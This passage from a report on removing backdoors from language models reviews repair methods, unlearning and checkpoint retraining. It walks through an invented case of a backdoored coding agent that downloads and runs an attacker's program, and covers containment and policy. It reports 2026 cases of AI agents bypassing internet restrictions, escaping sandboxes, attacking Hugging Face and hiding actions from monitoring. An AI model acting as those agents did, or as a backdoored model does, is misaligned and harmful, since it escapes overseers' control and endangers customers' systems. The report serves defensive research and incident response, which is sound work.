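| Llama-2-7B | Biased opinions | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | Biased opinions | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% | 2.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Biased opinions | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 3.4 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
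| Llama-2-7B | Refusals | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusals | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Refusals | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Inserted code | 63.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| CodeLlama-13B | Inserted code | 73.0% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

(The paper prints 92.09% for refusals in the unrepaired Llama-2-7B, but its five individual results average 84.1%.)

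These are large reductions for so little work. The paper's claim that the method consistently brings attack success below 5% is slightly too strong, since it did so in only 28 of the 32 individual cases. The worst result was a 25% success rate, for an attack that used a composite trigger to make Llama-2-13B refuse requests.

Min and colleagues say the method preserves helpfulness, because the repaired models mostly score close to the unrepaired ones or better. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of clean examples gave higher scores in every row, so the consistency penalty seems to lower helpfulness somewhat.

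Choosing α is a bigger problem. With the original setting, one attack on Llama-2-7B still succeeded 19.6% of the time, and raising α by 1 brought this below 3%. The researchers could see that α needed raising because they knew the trigger. A developer who doesn't know it couldn't tell that the attack still worked, and couldn't set α very high as a precaution, because that lowered helpfulness.

One of the attacks uses the trigger from *Sleeper Agents*, but Min and colleagues didn't test the method on Anthropic's models. They planted all their backdoors with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts changes to a few directions in the space of possible weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that *Sleeper Agents* used full fine-tuning, which can spread a change over many more directions. A backdoor planted this way may be harder to remove. Min and colleagues also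 left testing against attackers who know about the method to future work. They suggest that such an attacker might train the backdoor to cause smaller jumps between layers.

### Locphylax

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the language-technology conference ACL in 2026, describes a method called Locphylax. Like Kim and Lee's defensive poisoning, it plants harmless backdoors and then trains them away.

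The developer chooses two triggers and trains the suspect model to answer both with the same harmless sentence. The loss for this stage is

loss = L(clean) + L(trigger 1) + L(trigger 2) + α × spread

Each L is the ordinary training loss on one group of examples. The spread measures how far the final-layer activations for the two triggers lie from the centres of both groups, so reducing it pulls the groups together.

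Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger tends to join this cluster and also produce the harmless sentence. They call this overwriting the attacker's answer. The next stage uses the loss given earlier for a known trigger, but with the developer's triggers instead of the attacker's. Since all the backdoors now behave alike, teaching the model to ignore the developer's triggers should also make it ignore the attacker's unknown one.

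The main experiment used three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. The attacker's trigger was a word, a phrase or a whole paragraph. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and trigger, the attack success rate fell from about 96% to 4.4%, and the highest rate was 9.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left the average at about 74%.

Accuracy on the film reviews rose very slightly in all three models. On a general-knowledge test, the repaired models scored about half a percentage point higher than the backdoored ones. The repair therefore did little damage to those two abilities, but neither test would detect a decline in writing long answers or using tools.

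The method also worked on backdoors that attackers planted by editing weights directly or by corrupting the ratings used in reinforcement learning. In a test with 26 prompts, the payload came after an opening refusal instead of at the start of the answer. The unrepaired models produced the payload on 25 or 26 of the prompts, and the repaired models never produced it.

Some evidence also supports the explanation. In one model, Lin and colleagues disabled single attention heads in the layers that the backdoor relied on most. Disabling one head reduced the success of the attacker's trigger by 40% on average before the new backdoors were added, and by 94% afterwards. This suggests that the old backdoor had come to depend on the same parts of the model as the new ones.

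The lead of 28 to 69 points over other methods claimed in the paper's abstract seems to leave out the closest competitor, Fine-Mixing. That method blends the suspect weights with clean ones, and it left an average attack success rate of about 18.5% in the main experiment, only 14 points behind the paper's method. But Fine-Mixing needs a clean version of the model, which doesn't exist if the pretraining data was poisoned.

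Either method is well worth trying in an emergency, because both need little compute and neither requires knowing the trigger. But nobody has compared them on the same backdoored models, and neither paper includes tests on a backdoor planted during pretraining, an agent that runs commands, or a model with more than 13 billion weights. Kim and Lee's version of the idea failed badly when they planted six triggers instead of four, which is a reason for caution about Locphylax too.

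In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues tested defences from one stage of training against attacks from another and found that the defences rarely worked. How well a defence worked also depended on the architecture of the model and on whether the model had already had safety training. A frontier model will therefore probably respond differently from the models in these papers.

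### Removal without detection

Testing cannot confirm that a repair has removed a backdoor that no test can find. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can still remove such a backdoor in certain cases. They compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Two of them had co-written *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, which showed how to hide a backdoor from every practical test.

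The method builds on an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with many values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains nothing, because the user hardly ever asks the program to add that pair directly.

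Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models whose correct answers follow, or nearly follow, one of three kinds of function.

**Linear functions.** To find the answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random inputs, x₁ and x₂, on a straight line through x*. The suspect model gives its answers for these two, and the defender extends the line:

answer for x* ≈ f(x₁) + s × (f(x₂) − f(x₁))

Here f is the suspect model, and s is the distance from x₁ to x* divided by the distance from x₁ to x₂ (negative if x* and x₂ lie in opposite directions from x₁). The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The defender chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, on which the model is usually right. But extending the line magnifies small errors. With n input numbers, the error bound grows by a factor of 20n, so for n = 1,000 the model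 must be accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs to guarantee an answer within one unit. A refined version reduces this growth if the errors in the true data are random and not malicious.

A similar method works for polynomials, which can multiply inputs together, but errors can grow much faster, roughly as n raised to a multiple of the polynomial's degree.

**Fourier-heavy functions.** Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of simple patterns, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". The function is Fourier-heavy if every pattern that matters has a large enough weight. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The defender queries the suspect model to find the important patterns, then estimates their weights from trusted data. This produces a new model, whereas the methods for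 linear functions and polynomials correct one answer at a time.

None of this requires access to the weights or any assumption about how the attacker hid the backdoor. The suspect model only has to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest sample. But the defender must know that the correct answers have the right mathematical form, such as a linear function of the input, and the proofs require inputs from a known distribution. Language meets neither condition. For example, the correct reply to a request for a recipe is not a linear function of the words in the request.

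Goldwasser and colleagues also explain that the simpler defence of querying the model at points close to the original input doesn't work against backdoors, because an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of the input. By the same reasoning, asking the cooking assistant five paraphrases of a question about Ghent would not help, since all five would still be about Ghent.

### Unlearning the poisoned documents

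When the developer has found the poisoned documents, it can try machine unlearning, which is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, using much less compute than retraining. Researchers developed much of it so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data, but it also seems well suited to removing poison.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. The test models were GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights fine-tuned to judge film reviews, and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The poison included a backdoor in GPT-2, pictures meant to make the classifier mislabel particular targets,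 and others meant to lower its overall accuracy.

No method removed every kind of poison, and success against one kind did little to predict success against another. Continuing to train on clean data largely repaired the classifier's general accuracy, raising it from 69.6% to 86.7% in the worst-poisoned case, compared with 89.2% for retraining, but it usually failed against targeted attacks. Reversing the training on poisoned examples helped against targeted attacks on the classifier but not against those on GPT-2. It also reduced the classifier to guessing when used against images meant to lower general accuracy. *MUBox* (2025), a later set of tests on an image classifier, also found that results varied greatly with the type of attack.

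Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned examples seem to move the weights further than the same number of clean ones, so reversing their effect takes more training than the method's budget allows. They also seem to move the weights in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so training on clean examples may not reverse the change, however long it continues.

They checked both explanations on simple linear models, where they could calculate the necessary shift exactly, so it is uncertain how well the explanations apply to large language models. But the second would help explain why training on triggered prompts usually works better than more clean training, since triggered prompts can move the weights back along the direction the poison pushed them.

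The study also shows how a developer could be misled about whether unlearning has worked. Most of the methods did well on a common test, which checks whether the deleted examples are still unusually easy for the model to predict. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive test. They had added faint random noise to some training examples and recorded it, and after unlearning they still found traces of that noise in the model's gradients.

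A developer will seldom have a complete list of the poisoned data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) adapts one of the eight unlearning methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested to this situation. The adapted method lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the original. Even so, unlearning is not yet reliable enough to use on a dangerous backdoor without testing the actual trigger afterwards.

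### Retraining from a checkpoint

The surest way to remove a backdoor is to go back to a checkpoint from before it formed and train again on clean data. How much training must be repeated depends on when the poisoned data entered the run.

Suppose 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through pretraining. If n documents are spread evenly, the expected position of the kth is

k / (n + 1)

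The first of the 250 is therefore likely to appear about 0.4% of the way through (1/251), and the hundredth about 40% of the way through (100/251). A developer who wants a checkpoint from before any poisoned data appeared would have to repeat almost the whole run.

Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents, so the developer might decide that 99 are harmless and restart just before the hundredth. The developer would still have to repeat about 60% of pretraining, or 54 days of a 90-day run, and then all of post-training. Because the documents are placed at random, the position of the hundredth varies, and the repeated pretraining would usually take between 49 and 60 days.

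The table shows how the answer changes with the timing of the poison and the amount the developer is willing to leave in.

| Where the 250 documents fall | Documents left in | Restart point | Days to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly through the run | 0 | 0.4% | 90 |
| Evenly through the run | 49 | 20% | 72 |
| Evenly through the run | 99 | 40% | 54 |
| In the first tenth | 99 | 4% | 86 |
| In the last tenth | 99 | 94% | 5 |
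| In the last tenth | 0 | 90% | 9 |

The repair requires much less retraining if the poisoned data is clustered late in the run. If all the poison arrived in the last tenth of the run, the developer could return to a clean checkpoint and lose only nine days. This might happen if the poison came from a source that the developer added towards the end, such as a high-quality collection used in midtraining. If the poison was only in the post-training data, the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only post-training.

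These figures hold only if the developer saved checkpoints often enough, since restarting from one saved a week too early adds a week, and if the new run goes at the same speed as the old one. Most importantly, 99 documents must be harmless. Souly and colleagues' two largest models began to produce gibberish after 100 to 125 documents, which leaves little margin, and a different payload might need far fewer or far more. Clean training after the restart could weaken whatever the model had begun to learn from the 99, but perhaps only slowly.

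The calculation also assumes that the developer removes every poisoned document from the remaining training data. Schoepf and Foster warn that retraining can bring a backdoor back if unidentified poison remains. Restarting at 40% leaves no margin for missed documents, because the model has already learned from 99 poisoned ones. Restarting at 20% takes another 18 days but allows the filter to miss some. The model would have seen 49 poisoned documents, and a filter that caught three-quarters of the other 201 would keep the total to about 99.

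To choose a checkpoint to restart from, the developer needs a record of the order in which the model processed its training data. Without that record, even a developer with a complete list of poisoned documents can't tell which checkpoints were saved before the model was trained on them.

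## Carrying out an emergency patch: containment, release and warning others

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that 40,000 businesses use to write software and run their servers. A security researcher sends the company a bank's logs. In three sessions, an employee asked the agent to install routine software, and the agent added a command that downloaded and ran a program from a server nobody at the bank recognised. The researcher suspects a backdoor triggered by the bank's name in a file path.

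The case is invented, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* planted a backdoor of this kind in small models. OpenAI's response to other incidents in 2026 gives some idea of how fast a large developer can act.

### Confirming the report

The company should check the more ordinary explanations first. The agent may have read a web page containing hidden instructions, which would be prompt injection rather than a fault in the weights. Malware on the bank's computers may have altered the command. The model may have made up a download address that a criminal later registered. Somebody may have tampered with the system prompt, the standing instructions the company adds to every conversation. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an altered system prompt could contain a backdoor's trigger.

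Engineers can rerun the bank's requests on an isolated copy of the agent, with the original system prompt and weights whose hash matches that of the released version. The copy should have no internet access, so that no outside page can influence it. If the command still appears, they can replace the bank's name with the names of other companies. If the command then disappears, the bank's name is probably the trigger or part of it.

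A few failed attempts to reproduce the behaviour are weak evidence that the backdoor is absent. A tester would need five requests to have a 95% chance of seeing the command from the largest model, 26 for the middle one and about 430 for the smallest, based on the single-attempt success rates of the file-path backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. If the researcher has misidentified the trigger, thousands of requests might fail to produce it.

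Meanwhile the company has to decide how to treat an alarm that may be false. In its own research, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI uses a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

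The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but it depends on a reliable way to stop the run. In September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs bypassed the company's internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Staff halted it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

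Pausing a training run mostly hurts the developer, but switching off a product hurts its customers. One email would hardly justify cutting off 40,000 businesses within half an hour, but the company could suspend the agent at the bank and take other steps that cause little disruption and are easy to undo while the engineers run their tests.

### Limiting the harm

The easiest step is to block the server that the backdoor contacts, since the model has probably learned one fixed address. The company can block that address wherever it runs the agent itself and ask customers to block it on their own machines. This would not stop a backdoor that deletes files or writes insecure code.

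Withdrawing the agent altogether stops every backdoor, known or unknown, in all the copies the company controls. But some customers will rely on the agent. A firm that uses it for overnight repairs to hospital software may have nobody ready to do the job by hand, so a sudden withdrawal could cause more damage than the backdoor. The company could instead withdraw the agent from the bank and similar targets and give everyone else a restricted version.

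One restriction is to let the agent propose commands but not run them. Many programmers could keep working this way, although a hurried employee might copy the attacker's command into a terminal. The company could also put the agent in a sandbox, an environment where its commands cannot reach the customer's passwords, other computers or the open internet. A coding agent has to download software, so the sandbox would need to allow access to a short list of approved sources.

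Sandboxes have flaws too. When OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A backdoored agent that repeats one memorised command should be much easier to contain than agents that are trying to escape, unless the command fetches a program written to attack the sandbox.

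Asking a person to confirm risky commands works only if the questions are rare. Suppose 40,000 customers' agents run 10 million commands a day, of which 10,000 download and run a program. Asking about every command would mean 250 questions per customer per day, and people would soon approve them without reading. Asking only about downloads would mean one question per customer every four days. Even then, an employee who has just asked for an installation will expect a download, so the question should show where the program comes from and whether the company has approved that source.

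Automated monitoring can check many more commands than people can. OpenAI describes a system in which small classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. These examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies widely between tasks. A developer that already had such a system could probably add the bank's pattern to it within hours, while one without it would have to build it during the emergency.

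Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check each other's work. A customer could likewise have another company's model review every command. The protection is weaker if both companies trained on the same poisoned pages, since the second model might not flag the command.

### Going back to an older model

If the company puts last year's model back into service, that model may have the same backdoor. Developers reuse data, and the poison may already have been in a web archive that both models trained on.

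This inference fits the experiments, but nobody has tested two generations of a commercial model for a shared backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poison added during pretraining survived clean post-training and left scores on ordinary tests unchanged. A year of use without problems is therefore weak evidence that the older model is clean.

The older model is also likely to be smaller. In that experiment, smaller models produced the attacker's command less often. The older model might therefore do less damage, but testers would need many more requests to find out whether it was backdoored.

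Dates would show more reliably than tests whether the older model learned from the poisoned data. If the earliest poisoned page appeared in March and the company finished collecting data for the older model in January, that model cannot have learned from the page. The company needs data records to establish this. Without them, it should test the older model at least as hard as the new one and keep the same restrictions. Either way, it should expect complaints, because the older model will fail at some tasks that customers rely on. The older model may also lack later protections against other attacks.

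### Halting the next model

By this time the company is probably training a successor on much of the same data. Each extra day adds to the cost of a run that it may have to throw away, so it has good reason to pause the run while it searches for the poisoned data.

OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, neither time because of a backdoor. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. In August, the company announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

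OpenAI says the stronger security requirements caused great cost and delays to its research. Fortune (2026) reported outside experts' estimate that the computing power for investigating the attack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million, though the actual figure is not public.

After the agent escaped its internet restrictions, OpenAI stopped that run, and then all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. It announced the pause on 25 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

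Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported three weeks later. During the pause, OpenAI had used its own agents to look for ways out of the research environment and had fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune reports that the pause lasted 11 days, apparently counting from the incident on 20 September. Only six of those days came after the public announcement.

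Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

The pauses show that frontier developers can halt training at short notice, even in a race with competitors, but they are weaker evidence that a developer could repair a backdoor quickly. OpenAI's problem was in its networks and controls, which engineers could fix and test with new attacks within days, whereas pretraining a clean model can take months. OpenAI also described resuming training and "internal inference", so its customers probably kept their existing products. The company in the bank case, by contrast, has to interrupt a service that people are using.

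Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying it would not resume training the model that got round the restrictions, even though training had already penalised the behaviour correctly. This detail from September is closer to the bank case, and it shows that a developer will sometimes abandon a model it could have tried to correct.

### Choosing a repair

The company's data records largely determine which repairs are possible. Without them, the company might not know whether the poisoned data came from the web or from a contractor, and could retrain the model on the same data.

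Banerjee and Aarne describe a complete audit trail that stores the weights, gradients, settings, random seeds and data for each step of training, which they expect to create major storage bottlenecks. A list of which documents the model trained on, and when, would take far less space and be enough to answer most of the questions that matter in an emergency.

Compute is the next obstacle. Repeating pretraining from a clean checkpoint could take most of the compute used in the original run, and the company's processors are already busy serving customers, training the next model and running the investigation. The company might therefore start the retraining while it trains the current model to ignore the known trigger and keeps that model's restrictions in place.

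Suppose the bank makes 20 triggered requests a day, and the agent produces the command on half of them. That is ten attacks a day, or 540 over a 54-day retraining. If the block on the attacker's server reaches 95% of the bank's machines, 27 attacks would get through. If the quick repair also cuts the share of triggered requests that produce the command from 50% to 1%, the expected number falls to about 0.5 (20 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 54).

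This assumes that the two measures fail independently. A second version of the backdoor, using a different server and a slightly different trigger, might get past both. The bank would be wise to stop using the agent for installations until the retrained model is ready. Customers at less risk might accept the temporary repair.

### Testing and releasing it

The company has to test the repaired model with fresh variants of the trigger and also check for regressions, or things that worked before the patch and no longer do. An agent that has learned to avoid the attacker's command might refuse all downloads, or do poor work whenever the bank's name appears. The tests should therefore include plenty of ordinary work at the bank.

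Small regressions are hard to detect quickly. Suppose the old and new versions are each tested on a different set of 1,000 coding tasks, and each solves about 70%. Chance alone could put their scores up to about four percentage points apart. With 10,000 tasks each, the margin falls to about 1.3 points. Giving both versions the same tasks helps, because neither can get an easier set by chance.

A developer has to be willing to act on bad results. In September 2026, OpenAI postponed the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. But holding back a new model leaves customers with the old one. The company in the bank case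 has a backdoored model in use, so it may reasonably release an imperfect repair if the alternative is worse.

Outside testers should also check the repair, because otherwise customers would have only the developer's word that it works. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. The Straits Times reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

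Before release, Banerjee and Aarne would require that several people authorise the new model and that an independent check confirm the deployed weights match the approved checkpoint. These steps take little time and stop an insider from substituting another version during the rush.

Software companies often release an update to a small group first. Doing this with a patched model is a good way to find regressions but a poor way to check whether the backdoor is gone. If the company starts with a random 1% of its customers, there is a 99% chance that the bank is not among them, and nobody else in the group is likely to use the trigger.

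### Machines, code and other models

Repairing the agent does not remove the attacker's program from the bank's computers. The bank has to treat this as an ordinary break-in, isolating the affected machines and changing any passwords the program could have read. Other customers need to know which versions of the agent had the backdoor, when they were in use and what to look for in their logs. In a similar effort, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents by late October 2026, as part of a review that began after the July attack. The company in the bank case would have to reach 40,000 customers in less time.

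The attacker's command at least leaves a clear trace in the logs. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that writes subtle security flaws into American software, which its developer discovers only nine months later. By then, nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, and companies and government agencies have to rewrite years of work. The scenario is deliberately extreme, but it gives customers a reason to record which version of an agent wrote which code, so that they need to check only part of their software.

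Other models may have inherited the backdoor. Developers often train new models on the output of existing ones, and a customer may have trained a small in-house model on the agent's transcripts. Searching those transcripts will find the attacker's command if it appears there, but won't detect influence that passes through harmless-looking text, as in subliminal learning. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each piece of synthetic training data. With that record, the company could list every model that had learned from the backdoored agent and test each one.

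### Warning other developers

If the poisoned data came from public web pages, competitors may have trained on it too. Software companies have a well-established way of handling flaws that others may share. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI disclosed the flaw, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions and published a record of it. Users can now look up the flaw, check which version they have and update it.

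Poisoned training data doesn't fit this procedure well. A poisoned web page belongs to a website, an archive has a copy, and several datasets may contain filtered versions of the archive. If the website deletes the page, the copies remain, and people who use a model usually cannot find out whether it was trained on one of them.

The Brotli case had a similar gap. The programmers corrected the underlying mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time, so users kept running the faulty one.

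The nearest precedent for warning others about poisoned data is probably that of Carlini and colleagues. They told the maintainers of image datasets about the expired domains and persuaded six of them to publish hashes. This worked because each dataset had a maintainer who could act. For pages in Common Crawl, the company would have to warn other developers directly.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement under which large AI developers share security information. Banerjee and Aarne welcome it but say it lacks government participation and legal protection. Competition law restricts what rival companies may tell each other about their business, and the existing exemptions for cybersecurity do not necessarily cover warnings about poisoned data. For example, a warning might reveal which sources a company trains on, and the company's lawyers might delay it for days while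 they consider this.

Official guidance covers poisoned datasets, but mainly how to prevent the poisoning. *AI Data Security*, voluntary guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with the National Security Agency and foreign partners in May 2025, discusses poisoned web data and recommends hashes, digital signatures and provenance records. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also voluntary and published the same year, defines poisoning and backdoor attacks and reviews defences against them.

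Banerjee and Aarne's statement that no framework gives concrete guidance on protecting the integrity of AI systems is therefore a little too strong, at least for data. But these documents are more useful to a developer securing its own data than to one that needs to warn a competitor quickly.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a warning system, because companies that sign it agree to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The bank's break-in might well qualify. But EU law defines a serious incident largely by the harm it causes, so a poisoned dataset that a developer discovers before it has hurt anyone might not qualify, even though sharing that early discovery would help other developers most.

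### Two proposals for the US government

Banerjee and Aarne want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up an information-sharing centre for AI. The White House's AI Action Plan already calls for one, but they say that version is meant for operators of critical infrastructure that use AI. Theirs would also include the companies that develop frontier models, the operators of their data centres and the national security agencies. Companies would report incidents and new kinds of attack, and the agencies would pass on what they knew about the attackers. The department would also state that competition law permits companies to share news of attacks such as data poisoning.

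This is one of four recommendations. NIST would write voluntary standards with three levels of protection. The lowest would protect against about ten skilled attackers with up to $1 million, and the highest against a government that could commit 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion over several years. Federal research agencies would hire three programme managers to work on detecting tampered models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling untrusted systems.

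The remaining recommendation is to run exercises in which intelligence staff try to break into developers' systems and private security firms try to poison the developers' models. One or two developers would volunteer at first. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

The think tank IFP proposes putting similar work into a single new AI Security Office under the Departments of Commerce and Defense. A $250 million pilot would pay for a red team to attack developers' data selection and post-training, and a blue team to assess the available defences and look for gaps. The office would have fewer than 200 staff and spend about 80% of its money on outside contractors. If the pilot worked, Congress could expand it into a programme costing billions.

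IFP argues that nobody else is both willing and able to do this. The leading companies are racing each other and have too few specialists to build the tools separately. Non-profits have too little money. IFP thinks IARPA's TrojAI programme addressed the right problem, but on too small a scale and without close ties to the companies that build frontier models. That criticism is fair, since TrojAI did little work on models with more than 7 billion weights. But IFP overstates its case when it claims that there are no known ways to detect, prevent or mitigate these attacks, because BAIT and CROW work on some backdoors in small models. Nobody knows how well they work on a frontier model, but a blue team with access to one could test them.

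Both proposals are modeled on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which US government hackers simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. IFP notes that it exposed poor coordination in the response as well as weak networks. An exercise about a backdoored agent could similarly reveal, for instance, that a company has no record of which models trained on which pages, or that nobody knows whom to call at a competitor.

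For the company that has the bank's logs, the information-sharing centre would be the most useful of these ideas, and it would probably cost little compared with the research. The red teams might take years to produce better repairs, and they would have trouble with the kind of poisoning in the bank case. Banerjee and Aarne say they are unsure how to test attacks on pretraining, because the poison has to survive all the later training before anyone can tell whether it worked. If it worked on a real model and proved hard to remove, the developer might have to start again. They therefore want the exercises to use isolated copies of the training systems, though they accept that this makes the exercises less realistic. Training small models from scratch on deliberately poisoned data, as academic researchers already do, is safer but doesn't show how the same attacks would affect frontier models.

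IFP's pilot would cost as much as 17 to 62 investigations like OpenAI's, going by the experts' estimate, and the companies that profit from the models could arguably pay for their own security. Banerjee and Aarne reply that market incentives alone are unlikely to produce the necessary research. They also concede that many of their security measures would slow developers' work, which makes companies reluctant to adopt them.

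Secrecy is a more serious problem. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results of the exercises to keep them from becoming instructions for attackers, and share anonymous lessons among the participating companies. The people who maintain open datasets, and smaller developers who train on them, might then hear nothing, although they could often remove the poison. IFP's office could classify or declassify tools and data on a schedule announced in advance, so that outsiders would at least have a date.

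Openness also has risks. Attackers can adapt their poison to a published filter, and publishing a trigger can put people in danger, depending on the payload. If the backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, anyone who learns the trigger can use it on unrepaired models. If the backdoor only fetches a program from the attacker's server, the trigger is of little use to anyone except the attacker, who already knows it.

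The company could still warn other developers without publishing the trigger or the poisoned text. It could send them hashes of the poisoned documents to check against their own data. But a hash matches only an exact copy, and developers clean the same web page in different ways, so the company would also have to send the web addresses and collection dates. To find reworded versions of the poison, the other developers would need to see some of the text, and the company would have to trust them with it.
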